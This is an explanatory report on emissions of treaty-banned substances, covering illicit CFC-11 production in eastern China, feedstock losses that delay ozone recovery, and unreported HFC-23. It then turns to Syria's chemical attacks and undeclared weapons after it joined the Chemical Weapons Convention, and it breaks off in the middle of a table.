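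Old foam was unlikely to have caused such a fast rise, because foam ages slowly and owners demolish old buildings over decades. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the industrial countries, where builders had used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Some CFC-11 forms by accident when factories make HCFC-22, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amount to be small and thought that factories would capture most of it. NOAA also considered whether someone was using up an old stockpile, but believed that little CFC-11 existed outside foam.

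The rise in CFC-11 emissions was the first sustained increase for any of the three most abundant CFCs since limits on production began in the late 1980s. The scientists had not found a factory, so they inferred unreported new production by ruling out other explanations. Their argument was weakest on how much CFC-11 remained in existing foam and equipment and how fast it leaked, since nobody has measured either directly.

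### Tracing the gas to eastern China

To find the source, researchers needed stations closer to it. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used Gosan, on Jeju Island in South Korea, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Both stations take readings every hour or two. The readings match the global background when the wind comes from the open ocean and spike above it when the wind comes from an industrial region. Spikes at Gosan grew from 2013 onwards, and some reached 50 to 70 ppt above background.

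The researchers estimated emissions from these spikes using inverse modelling. For each reading, a computer model used weather records to calculate where the air had been and how much a given emission from each place would have raised the reading. The researchers started with a rough guess at a map of emissions, calculated the spikes it would have produced, and adjusted the map until the calculated spikes matched the measured ones.

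Suppose that on a certain day every 1,000 tonnes of yearly emissions from one province would raise the reading by 2 ppt. If the reading is 10 ppt above background and the air has crossed only that province, the province must be emitting at a rate of 5,000 tonnes a year. In practice, the air crosses several provinces, and the researchers separate their emissions by combining thousands of readings taken under different winds.

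The simulated winds are the largest source of error in this method, so four research groups worked independently, each with its own inverse method, using two atmospheric models and two sets of weather data between them. All four found that emissions from eastern China had more than doubled. They were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. The largest increases were in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions did not increase significantly in the Korean peninsula or western Japan. A separate study, using air samples from Taiwan and a different method, also estimated an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year.

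"Eastern China" here means nine provinces and cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, where about 35 per cent of the Chinese population lives. The two stations cannot reliably detect emissions from the rest of the country.

Data from eastern China strengthened the evidence against old foam as the source. China's entire bank was an estimated 54,000 tonnes in 2013, and eastern China alone emitted about 56,000 tonnes between 2014 and 2017. Old foam could have supplied this only if the entire bank had escaped within four years. Even if the bank was much larger than estimated, its leak rate would have had to rise about tenfold.

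The rise in eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Later estimates put the share at 60 per cent, with an uncertainty of 40 percentage points. On the central figures, roughly 6,000 of the 13,000 extra tonnes a year came from elsewhere, but given the uncertainty, eastern China could have produced nearly all of the increase. The other monitored regions can be largely ruled out. Emissions fell in the United States and probably in north-western Europe, and stayed at about 300 tonnes a year in Australia. A 2016 aircraft survey of northern India implied national emissions of about 1,700 tonnes a year, too little to have driven the global rise. The remainder could have come from western or southern China, or from a region with no nearby monitoring station.

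### Why foam makers used a banned gas

Air measurements cannot show who was using the gas or why. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency approached Chinese foam makers and their suppliers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11 and said this was common in the industry. Reporters from the *New York Times* also found foam makers using it. Three of the scientists explain in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that these accounts seemed to confirm that production and use had continued into 2018, but could not show how much gas was involved.

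Foam makers need a blowing agent, a gas or easily evaporated liquid that forms bubbles in plastic as it sets. In rigid insulation the bubbles stay closed, and the trapped gas helps keep heat in. CFC-11 worked well as a blowing agent for this insulation. The most widely used replacement in developing countries was HCFC-141b, which does at most about a tenth as much damage to ozone. HCFC-141b was also due to be phased out, and developing countries faced their first limits on it in 2013, the year CFC-11 emissions began to rise.

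The companies told the Environmental Investigation Agency that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. The limits on HCFCs may have made this price difference matter more. A foam maker whose supply of HCFC-141b was shrinking could pay for newer gases that do not harm ozone, or return to CFC-11. The University of Bristol article offers this as a possible explanation for the timing, and Western, Redington and colleagues (2022) confirm in *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* that reported HCFC-141b use in developing countries peaked in 2013. Nobody has shown that the limits caused the switch, but the explanation fits both the date and the interviews. If it is right, restricting the substitute helped revive demand for the banned CFC-11.

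### China's response and the fall in emissions

Chinese authorities promised to crack down on illegal production. By May 2019 they had found and closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. In November 2018 the parties to the ozone treaty asked its scientific panel for a full report on the emissions. That report became the review by Chipperfield and colleagues.

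By then emissions were falling. The review team asked the parties to delay its delivery into 2021 so that it could include two new papers on the decline. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018, the same as the 2014–2017 average, to 52,000 in 2019, a drop of 26 per cent. The pandemic's economic slowdown came too late to explain this drop. In late 2019 and early 2020 the concentration was falling by 2.3 ppt a year, the fastest rate since measurements began in the 1970s.

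Eastern China's emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017 and slightly below their level before the rise. This fall made up about 60 per cent of the global decline, give or take 30 percentage points, which is similar to the region's share of the rise. On the central estimate, the other 40 per cent of the decline happened elsewhere, so either the publicity and enforcement also reached other illegal producers or those producers had depended on the same supply.

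The timing suggests that exposure was not the only reason CFC-11 emissions fell. Factories that make CFC-11 usually produce some CFC-12 as well, and they start from carbon tetrachloride, so leaks of these two chemicals can reveal a working plant. Eastern China's CFC-12 emissions dropped sharply after 2016, to a level indistinguishable from zero, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions fell around 2017. Both declines began one to two years before CFC-11 emissions fell. Some plants may therefore have cut production or closed before the *Nature* paper came out in May 2018, while foam makers went on using stored CFC-11. But carbon tetrachloride has many industrial sources, and factories can make CFC-11 with little CFC-12, so neither decline proves when production stopped.

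### How much was made, and how much is still in foam

Most of the illegally produced CFC-11 stays in the foam. Only 25 to 45 per cent escapes while factories make the gas and workers make and install the foam, so total production was probably two to four times the extra emissions.

Researchers estimated that unreported production in eastern China between 2013 and 2018 totalled 118,000 tonnes (range 74,000 to 165,000). By 2019, about 75,000 tonnes of this (range 46,000 to 112,000) was still in foam, and the other 43,000 tonnes or so had escaped. Unreported production averaged about 20,000 tonnes a year, close to the best-supported estimate for worldwide CFC smuggling in 1995. Relative to peak CFC-11 production of about 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s, the leakage rate was about 6 per cent.

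The global figure is higher and less certain. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the parties on industry, estimated that explaining the extra emissions after 2012 would take 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year, or 11 to 20 per cent of the same peak.

The new bank of CFC-11 will leak for decades, and its leaks count the same under the treaty as leaks from foam made before the ban. Chipperfield and colleagues project that the illegal production will add 60,000 to 200,000 tonnes to emissions between 2020 and 2060, on top of the 580,000 to 780,000 tonnes expected in the assessment panel's earlier scenarios. Closing the factories stopped the bank from growing, but the gas already in walls and refrigerators will escape unless someone recovers or destroys it.

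The damage to the ozone layer should be small because the high emissions lasted only a few years. They will delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 level by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years in the Antarctic ozone hole. A 2018 assessment estimated that if emissions had continued at 67,000 tonnes a year, ozone-destroying chlorine would have taken about 7 years longer to return to its 1980 level over the middle latitudes and about 20 years longer over the poles. CFC-11 also traps heat. Each year, the extra emissions from eastern China warmed the climate about as much as 35 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly what London emits, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*.

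### What depends on lifetimes and banks

Estimates of the excess differ mainly because researchers compare the same measured emissions with different baselines. For 2012–2019 Chipperfield and colleagues give three.

| Baseline for expected emissions | Excess CFC-11 emitted, 2012–2019 |
|---|---|
| The 2008–2012 average, held constant | 70,000 tonnes |
| The slow decline of 2002–2012, continued | 120,000 tonnes |
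| The assessment panel's inventory of foam and equipment | 175,000 to 440,000 tonnes |

The inventory gives the largest excess because it assumes that emissions from old equipment should have dropped steeply after 2010. This is questionable, because if large cooling machines stay in use longer, expected emissions for 2012–2017 would be close to the continued trend. Emissions from regions with no sign of illegal production do not settle the question, since they fell markedly in the United States but changed little elsewhere. The same uncertainty affects the claim that the problem ended in 2019. Emissions that year were back at their 2008–2012 level, but they could still have been 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes above what the old bank should have released.

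The assumed lifetime of CFC-11 affects the estimated level of emissions much more than the estimated increase. With a lifetime of 45 years instead of 57.5, the calculation in the first table gives emissions of 77,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 93,000 for 2015–2017. Both figures are about 25,000 tonnes higher than with the longer lifetime, but the increase between them is 16,000 tonnes instead of 17,000. An error in the lifetime shifts the estimate for every year by a similar amount, so it mostly cancels out when researchers compare two periods close together.

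Researchers estimate the CFC-11 bank by subtracting total past emissions from total past production. The bank is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a small error in either changes it greatly. In a simple calculation of this kind, Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions*, found that an atmospheric lifetime of 45 years would have left no CFC-11 in the bank by 2010, whereas a lifetime averaging about 63 years would have left almost a million tonnes. Raising assumed past production by 5 per cent made the bank about 50 per cent larger.

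They then combined production reports, leak rates and air measurements in a statistical model that allowed for errors in each. The model gave a larger bank than earlier assessments, partly because countries appeared to have under-reported production. This bank could account for much of the CFC-11 still reaching the air, but not for the rise after 2012. This is the strongest independent support for illegal production, because the rise remains unexplained even with a bank large enough to explain most other emissions.

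Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, also estimated the lifetimes. They put the lifetime of CFC-11 in 2010 at 49 years, which implies higher emissions than a longer lifetime would, and found that emissions from the old bank were falling faster than the total. They estimated that 23,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year came from sources other than the bank in 2014–2016, compared with the 13,000 in the *Nature* paper. The two figures measure different things, because the first is the gap between total emissions and the bank's emissions and the second is an increase over an earlier period.

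The same paper found 18,300 tonnes a year of unexplained CFC-12 emissions and 7,800 of CFC-113, though some of the CFC-113 may leak from factories that still legally make it as feedstock. If these estimates are right, the emissions from eastern China were only part of a larger problem. The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that errors in the lifetimes of the three gases are correlated. This is reasonable because the same winds and sunlight remove all three, but without it the estimate for CFC-11 is lower. The calculation also holds the old bank's leak rate constant after 2010.

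### The delay, and the gaps in monitoring

CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013. *Nature* received a paper on the increase by Montzka and colleagues in November 2017 and published it in May 2018, five years after the increase began. Researchers traced the source to eastern China in May 2019. Emissions from the region were already falling in 2018, and global emissions were back at their 2008–2012 level in 2019, but the papers documenting this decline did not appear until February 2021.

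Much of the first delay was unavoidable. Winds in the stratosphere follow a cycle of roughly two years, which can throw off the emissions calculated for any one year by about 6,000 tonnes, and sometimes by 10,000. An increase of 13,000 tonnes is hard to distinguish from a change in the wind until researchers have averaged three to five years of data. A smaller increase would take longer to confirm and might never be confirmed. An illegal operation releasing 5,000 tonnes a year, and perhaps producing 11,000 to 20,000, could probably stay hidden in the global figures for many years.

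Scientists need frequent measurements within about 1,000 kilometres of a source to locate it, and few regions have them. South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia are beyond the reach of the current stations. The scientists who traced the gas wrote that they would not have found the main sources if these had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. The Shangdianzi station near Beijing might have helped, but local contamination had made its CFC-11 readings unusable since mid-2011.

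The monitoring gaps remained when emissions of HCFC-141b rose by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020, although reported production was falling. Western and colleagues checked every region with enough measurements (north-western Europe, east Asia, the United States and Australia) and found that combined emissions there had, if anything, fallen. Those regions accounted for only about 30 per cent of global emissions. The team could not determine where the extra gas came from, or whether it escaped from discarded refrigerators or unreported production.

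## Emissions from uses the ozone treaty still permits

Factories that obey the Montreal Protocol also release ozone-depleting gases, because some of the exempt feedstock escapes before it reacts. These legal losses will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery by more years than the secret CFC-11 production in eastern China will.

### Why governments exempted feedstock

Feedstock harms the ozone layer only if it leaks, because the reaction that uses it destroys it. When governments revised the treaty in London in 1990, they urged one another to keep such leaks small. In 1994 the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimated that well-designed, well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of what they made. At that rate, a plant making 100,000 tonnes a year would lose about 500 tonnes.

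The panel also expected total feedstock emissions to fall by 2000. Carbon tetrachloride was a major feedstock for CFC-11 and CFC-12, and industrial countries were about to stop making both. Nobody expected other ozone-depleting gases to become important feedstocks.

Reimann, Western and colleagues showed in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) that neither assumption held. Reported feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, partly because manufacturers use ozone-depleting gases to make the replacements for CFCs. These were first HFCs and now also include hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), short-lived gases that are replacing HFCs. Manufacturers also turn HCFC-22 into non-stick plastics and HCFC-142b into a plastic for electric car batteries.

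The 2016 limits on HFCs increase demand for carbon tetrachloride, an older banned chemical, because refrigerant makers switching to HFOs need more of it as feedstock. Its use as feedstock grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year between 2014 and 2024.

### How much escapes

The 2022 ozone assessment estimated the loss rate for feedstocks by dividing global emissions, worked out from air measurements, by the production that countries reported. If countries report making 100,000 tonnes of a gas and air measurements indicate emissions of 3,000 tonnes, the loss rate is 3 per cent. For feedstocks other than carbon tetrachloride, the result was 2 to 4 per cent.

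This calculation assumes that the gas has no other important source, which is reasonable for CFC-113 and CFC-114. Very little of either remains in old equipment, so Reimann and colleagues attribute today's emissions mainly to feedstock plants and to factories that produce the gases unintentionally.

In 2024 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel instead added up the losses at each stage. It estimated that 2.5 per cent of the gas escapes during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent when other factories convert it, or 3.6 per cent in total. The two methods' results agree well, although the first method is sensitive to reporting errors. If a country understates its production, the loss rate looks higher than it is.

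A loss rate of 3.6 per cent is about seven times the 0.5 per cent originally assumed, and production has also grown. By weight, feedstock emissions are now roughly 19 times what they would have been with production at its 2000 level and losses of 0.5 per cent.

Factories emit some ozone-depleting gases as unintended by-products. Making the refrigerant HFC-125 also produces some CFC-115 and CFC-114, and making PVC plastic produces carbon tetrachloride. Reimann and colleagues estimate that CFC-115 emissions equal about 0.8 per cent of HFC-125 production. No current production process uses these by-products, so factories could in principle separate and destroy them, but the treaty does not restrict their release.

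### The delay to the ozone layer

Reimann and colleagues took these loss rates from earlier work and calculated how they would affect the ozone layer by 2100. They convert all ozone-depleting gases in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes into an equivalent amount of chlorine, and count the ozone layer as recovered when this amount returns to its 1980 level.

The three scenarios differ only in how much feedstock escapes from 2024 onwards. Emissions in the table are weighted by ozone damage and were about 90,000 tonnes of CFC-11 equivalent in 2024.

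| Feedstock losses from 2024 | Emissions in 2050 | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Current rates: 3.6 per cent for most gases, 4.3 for carbon tetrachloride | 63,000 tonnes | 2073 |
| The original assumption of 0.5 per cent | 30,000 tonnes | 2066 |
| None | 15,000 tonnes | 2065 |

At current rates, recovery comes seven years later (range 6 to 11) than under the original assumption. If the 0.5 per cent estimate had been right, the exemption would have delayed recovery by only about one year. The illegal CFC-11 production will delay recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide. That production largely stopped within a few years, but the feedstock projection assumes that losses continue for the rest of the century.

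The projection depends on how fast feedstock production grows. For carbon tetrachloride, which contributes most to the delay, Reimann and colleagues assumed growth of 4 per cent a year until 2034 and none afterwards. If production of every feedstock continued until 2050 on its trend of the past decade, the average delay would be well over ten years.

The 6-to-11-year range reflects different growth rates for production, not uncertainty about the loss rates. The loss rate is most uncertain for halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that is also a feedstock for an insecticide. The technology panel has discussed a rate of 26 per cent. Reimann and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive and used 3.6 per cent, but the higher rate would add four years.

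Feedstock losses also warm the climate. If they continue at current rates rather than the assumed 0.5 per cent, the extra emissions in 2050 would be equivalent to about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.8 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions in 2024.

### Carbon tetrachloride

By 2010, all countries had to stop producing carbon tetrachloride for uses that release it. Yet global emissions stayed at several tens of thousands of tonnes a year from 2010 to 2023. Researchers added up a 0.5 per cent loss from feedstock, accidental production in PVC plants, and leaks from landfills and old industrial sites, but the total was too small to explain these emissions.

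To close the gap, Reimann and colleagues raised the estimated loss rate for feedstock to 4.3 per cent, with 2 per cent escaping from plants that make the gas and 2.3 per cent from plants that use it. The higher rate is plausible, but it partly assumes that the missing gas came from legal plants. If some of it came from secret production, the true loss rate is lower. Even with the higher rate, they had to allow for 21,000 tonnes in 2022 from old sites and unexplained sources.

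Regional measurements show that eastern China is a major source of carbon tetrachloride. Scientists estimated that eastern Asia emitted about 16,000 tonnes a year in 2009–2016, and a later estimate for eastern China was 7,600 tonnes a year in 2021–2022. These figures do not show that emissions halved, because the first covers a larger area and averages eight years, while the second covers only two years, which may have been unusual.

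Some of the difference is probably a real decline, since eastern China's carbon tetrachloride emissions fell around 2017, when the illegal CFC-11 factories may have been closing. Measuring that decline would require estimates for the same area in both periods, preferably made with the same method. Even those estimates would not distinguish losses at legal feedstock plants from emissions linked to illegal production.

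### HFC-23, which states said they were destroying

HFC-23 does not damage the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and the parties brought it under the treaty in 2016. About 95 per cent of accidental HFC-23 production comes from factories that make HCFC-22 by adding fluorine to chloroform. If the reaction goes too far, some of the chloroform becomes HFC-23 instead, in an amount equal to 1 to 4 per cent of the HCFC-22 produced.

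Although the treaty is phasing out HCFC-22 as a refrigerant, total production rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2023 because developing countries made much more of it for feedstock. Since 2020, or the date of ratification if later, parties must destroy the HFC-23 from HCFC-22 plants "to the extent practicable".

The scientific panel's latest report on HFC-23, *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), compared emissions based on countries' reports with emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements. The two agreed closely from 1995 to 2014, differing by an average of 700 tonnes a year. During part of that period, a United Nations climate scheme supported and verified the destruction of HFC-23, mostly in China.

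The gap opened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes a year by 2019. Over the same years, the amount of HFC-23 that a few developing countries reported destroying or using as feedstock rose by more than 15,000 tonnes a year. Emissions should therefore have fallen steeply, but they rose to a peak of about 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018–2019.

Measured emissions of HFC-23 were 14,200 tonnes in 2023, but reports accounted for only about 2,000. The gap of 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes was about half of all the HFC-23 that factories reported generating that year.

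One possible cause is that factories destroyed less HFC-23 than countries reported. The gap between measured emissions and those implied by the reports opened just as reported destruction rose, which supports this explanation. Factories must be destroying some of the gas, though, because measured emissions were only about half of what HCFC-22 plants would release if they destroyed none. The gap narrowed after 2019 while reported destruction continued to rise, so destruction may have become more effective.

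The other possibility is that HFC-23 comes from sources that nobody has identified or that countries have underestimated. Besides HCFC-22 plants, the known sources include the manufacture of other fluorine chemicals and semiconductors, fire protection, and very cold refrigeration. The technology panel estimated emissions from all known sources at only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes a year, and found no missing source that could explain a sudden rise in 2015.

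Some HFC-23 also forms in the air when other fluorinated gases break down. In 2024 the scientific panel put this source at no more than 430 tonnes a year. Two later laboratory studies lowered that limit to about 215 tonnes, less than 2 per cent of the gap.

Measurements at Gosan in South Korea, a station that helped to trace the CFC-11, show that part of the unreported HFC-23 comes from eastern China. Emissions there peaked at 8,000 tonnes in 2019, fell to 4,600 in 2021 and were about 5,600 in 2023. China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country in 2023, and the difference explains about 40 per cent of the global gap between measured and reported emissions.

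Countries other than China also under-report HFC-23 emissions. Seven countries in north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with the 20 tonnes reported for 2022. South Korea and western Japan also emitted more than their governments reported. These amounts are tiny compared with the global gap, but they show that official figures can be far too low even in countries with well-funded regulators.

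More than half of global HFC-23 emissions remain untraced. The regions with measurements emitted about 6,100 tonnes in 2023, or 43 per cent of the total, and scientists have no estimates since 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. Those five countries accounted for only 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that factories reported generating in 2023, so if the reports are roughly right, HCFC-22 plants there could not account for most of the untraced gas. More of it could come from parts of China that Gosan cannot monitor, or from sources that no country has reported.

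### What breaks the treaty and what it allows

Identical emissions can be legal or illegal depending on where the gas came from and what someone intended to do with it.

| Event | Treaty rule | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedstock leaks from a plant | Parties have only urged one another to minimise losses | No |
| CFC-115 escapes from an HFC-125 plant | No limit on this by-product | No |
| A company makes CFC as feedstock but sells it to a foam maker | The gas counts as production | Yes |
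| An HCFC-22 plant vents HFC-23 that it could easily have destroyed | Destroy "to the extent practicable" | Yes |
| An HCFC-22 plant vents HFC-23 while its destruction equipment is broken | Destroy "to the extent practicable" | Arguable |

Air measurements cannot distinguish permitted emissions from illicit ones, because the gas is the same whether it came from a legal plant or a secret one. A legal plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year as feedstock and loses 4 per cent emits 4,000 tonnes a year. A secret factory that sells 4,000 tonnes a year as a cleaning solvent causes the same emissions once customers have used it.

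The source of CFC-11 emissions was easier to judge because almost no legal production could explain them. For gases with a large legal feedstock use, the feedstock exemption not only allows legal emissions but also makes illegal production harder to detect, because emissions from small illegal production can be mistaken for ordinary plant losses.

Air data show that actual emissions of HFC-23 exceed reported ones, but Montzka and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not show whether the cause is inaccurate reporting or an unexpected source. Compliance with the duty is also hard to judge because the treaty does not define "practicable" with a number. In projects that the treaty's fund pays for, the term corresponds to emissions of 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, whereas the global figure is 1.1 per cent. If most of the gas comes from HCFC-22 plants, some of them are almost certainly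 failing to meet the duty, but the air data do not show which.

The treaty has no inspectors, who could settle much of this by measuring how much gas enters and leaves each plant. According to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*, 14 civil society organisations called for better monitoring and reporting of HFC-23 and for action on regional gaps in measurement at the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The scientific panel has published the executive summary of its 2026 ozone assessment, and NOAA expects the full report, with updated chapters on these gases, at the end of the year.

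## Syria's chemical attacks and hidden weapons after it joined the ban

Unlike the ozone treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors. Syria joined in 2013 and let them supervise the destruction of a large arsenal, but it kept enough back to use nerve agent again. Its helicopters also dropped chlorine, which it could legally own.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent that can stop a person's breathing within minutes, hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. The attack led Syria to join the ban. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts at least 1,144 dead, and other estimates go up to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. United Nations inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used on civilians, but their mandate did not let them name the attacker. The Syrian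 government denied involvement and blamed rebels, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

Syria was not yet a party to the convention, so the Ghouta attack did not breach it. The attack was still a war crime under older rules against poison gas, but it does not count as leakage by a member. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, and threatened with American air strikes, Syria acceded on 14 September. The convention bound it from 14 October, and every later chemical attack by its forces was a breach.

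### The arsenal Syria declared

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, just under 2 per cent of the 72,000 tonnes that all possessor states have declared. Most of it was precursors, ingredients that soldiers would combine into nerve agent shortly before an attack. About 20 tonnes was mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs.

The Syrian army drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia during the civil war, and the last shipment left in June 2014. An American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material on a ship in the Mediterranean, and plants in Europe and the United States destroyed most of the rest. The destruction was complete by January 2016. The United States took until 2023 to finish destroying its own stockpile. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

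These achievements concern the declared stockpile. The inspectors never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete.

### How weapons survived the process

The inspectors check what a state declares but have no general right to search the country for anything it left out. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a search at short notice, called a challenge inspection, but no member requested one in Syria while Bashar al-Assad was president.

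The inspectors could still question Syria about inconsistencies, and did so for more than a decade. From 2014 they identified 26 issues in the declaration. The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* for May 2026 lists 7 as resolved and 19 as open. The open issues involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. One dispute was over roughly 2,000 bomb casings designed for chemicals. A 2017 Reuters investigation reported that Syria claimed to have converted them to conventional weapons, and that the inspectors could not confirm this.

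Nobody knows what share of its chemical weapons Syria kept, but an amount equal to even 1 per cent of what it declared could have been enough to repeat the Ghouta attack. That would be 13 tonnes. UN inspectors estimated that the larger rockets used at Ghouta held about 56 litres each, or roughly 60 kilograms of sarin, so 13 tonnes would fill more than 200 of them.

Syria did not need to hide its chlorine, because it was allowed to keep the chemical for treating water and inspectors cannot tell from the number of cylinders whether any are meant for attacks. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, the committee of member states that oversees its work, demanded that Syria declare any chlorine it held for prohibited purposes, but Syria declared none.

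### Khan Shaykhun and the end of the joint mechanism

The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether attackers had used chemicals in particular incidents. The mission could not assign responsibility, so in August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was responsible. The mechanism took up cases in which the mission had found that chemical use was at least likely.

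Their most consequential case was Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northern Syria. On the morning of 4 April 2017, people collapsed with convulsions, pinpoint pupils and foam at the mouth, which are typical effects of a nerve agent. About 90 died. Laboratories working for the OPCW found sarin or its breakdown products in victims and in material from a crater in a road. The Syrian government's own samples from the town, which it handed over, also contained sarin.

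The joint mechanism concluded in October 2017 that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack. Its experts found that the crater was consistent with a bomb dropped from an aircraft, and other evidence placed Syrian military aircraft near the town at the time. Metal filler caps from the site matched Syrian chemical bombs. The OPCW still had samples of the sarin precursor removed from Syria in 2014, and laboratories compared their impurities with those in traces from the attack. The impurities matched closely enough for the mechanism to conclude that the sarin had very probably been made with precursor from Syria's original stockpile.

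Assad called the attack a fabrication. Russia said Syrian aircraft had hit a warehouse where rebels were making chemical weapons, but it placed that strike between 11:30 and 12:30, several hours after the first casualties. Russian officials later argued that somebody had set off a device on the ground. The mechanism's experts judged an aerial bomb more likely, based on the shape of the crater and the damage around it.

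The investigation had weaknesses. The investigators judged Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit, and they took no samples when they visited the Syrian air base at Shayrat, which Russia criticised. Hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the apparent time of the attack. The mechanism could not tell whether this reflected staging or careless record-keeping in a crisis, and decided it did not change the conclusion. That seems right, because faulty admission times would not explain how sarin with the impurities of the Syrian stockpile reached the crater. Rebels could in principle have stolen precursor before 2014, but they had no aircraft.

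Russia had already vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the report was due. It vetoed two more proposals in November, and the mechanism closed. The fact-finding mission continued, but no international body specialising in chemical weapons could now name an attacker in Syria.

### The identification team and the 2021 suspension

Russia has no veto in the OPCW. At a special session in June 2018, the convention's members voted 82 to 24, with Russia opposed, to give the organisation the task of identifying perpetrators. The OPCW formed the Investigation and Identification Team to do this. The team investigates only incidents in which the OPCW has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and on which the joint mechanism never reported. It uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court requires,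 and passes its evidence to a UN body that helps prosecutors.

The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, shortly before the Khan Shaykhun attack. It attributed all three to the Syrian air force. Two involved sarin, and in the other a helicopter dropped chlorine on a hospital.

The Executive Council responded in July 2020 by giving Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights, including its vote, the first time they had done so to any state. Syria remained a member and was still bound by the convention, so the penalty was mainly a loss of standing, and Assad's government still did not meet any of the three demands.

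### Chlorine at Douma and Kafr Zeita

By April 2018 Syrian forces were close to capturing Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. On the evening of 7 April, two yellow cylinders of gas hit two apartment buildings. The identification team later named 43 people who died in one of them. The next day the rebels agreed to leave the town, which gives the attack an obvious military purpose.

Inspectors from the fact-finding mission reached the buildings two weeks later, after Syrian and Russian forces had taken control. Laboratories found no nerve agent in the inspectors' samples, but they found compounds that chlorine gas leaves when it reacts with wood and other materials. In March 2019 the mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Russia and Syria said that rescue workers had staged the scene, and Russia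 brought witnesses to The Hague who denied there had been a chemical attack.

The objections most worth attention came from inside the OPCW. Ian Henderson, an inspector who worked on the case, compared the damage to the cylinders with the holes in the roofs and concluded that someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand. Another inspector complained that his superiors had edited out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms, such as heavy foaming and sudden collapse, fitted chlorine. Both criticisms leaked in 2019.

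An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW found in 2020 that the two men had not seen all the evidence and had breached confidentiality. This challenged their claim to authority but left their technical arguments unanswered until the identification team addressed them in January 2023. Its experts modelled the impacts and found that cylinders dropped from a helicopter would have caused the damage seen. They also calculated that the released chlorine would have reached lethal concentrations inside the building very quickly, and found further chemical traces that pointed to highly concentrated gas. The team tested the claim of staging, found nothing to support it, and concluded that at least one Syrian Mi-8/17 helicopter, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinders.

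The reply on the cylinders is persuasive, but it depends on modelling, and outsiders cannot check everything the team used. It gets some support from the team's later findings on an attack at Kafr Zeita, described in the OPCW's progress report for February 2026. The attack took place on 1 October 2016, during a government offensive to stop a rebel advance on Hama. The team found that an Mi-8/17 helicopter, again under the Tiger Forces, dropped at least one yellow cylinder on a cave system. The cylinder burst about 300 metres from a hospital, and the chlorine injured 35 named people and affected dozens more. The same team investigated both attacks, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but anyone staging the Douma attack would have had to copy a method that Syrian forces had already used elsewhere.

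### Ten attributed attacks or several hundred

By January 2026 the joint mechanism and the identification team had attributed ten attacks to the Syrian government and three mustard agent attacks to Islamic State. Independent researchers count many more attacks.

| Source | Number of attacks | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint mechanism and identification team | 10 | Attacks attributed to the Syrian government |
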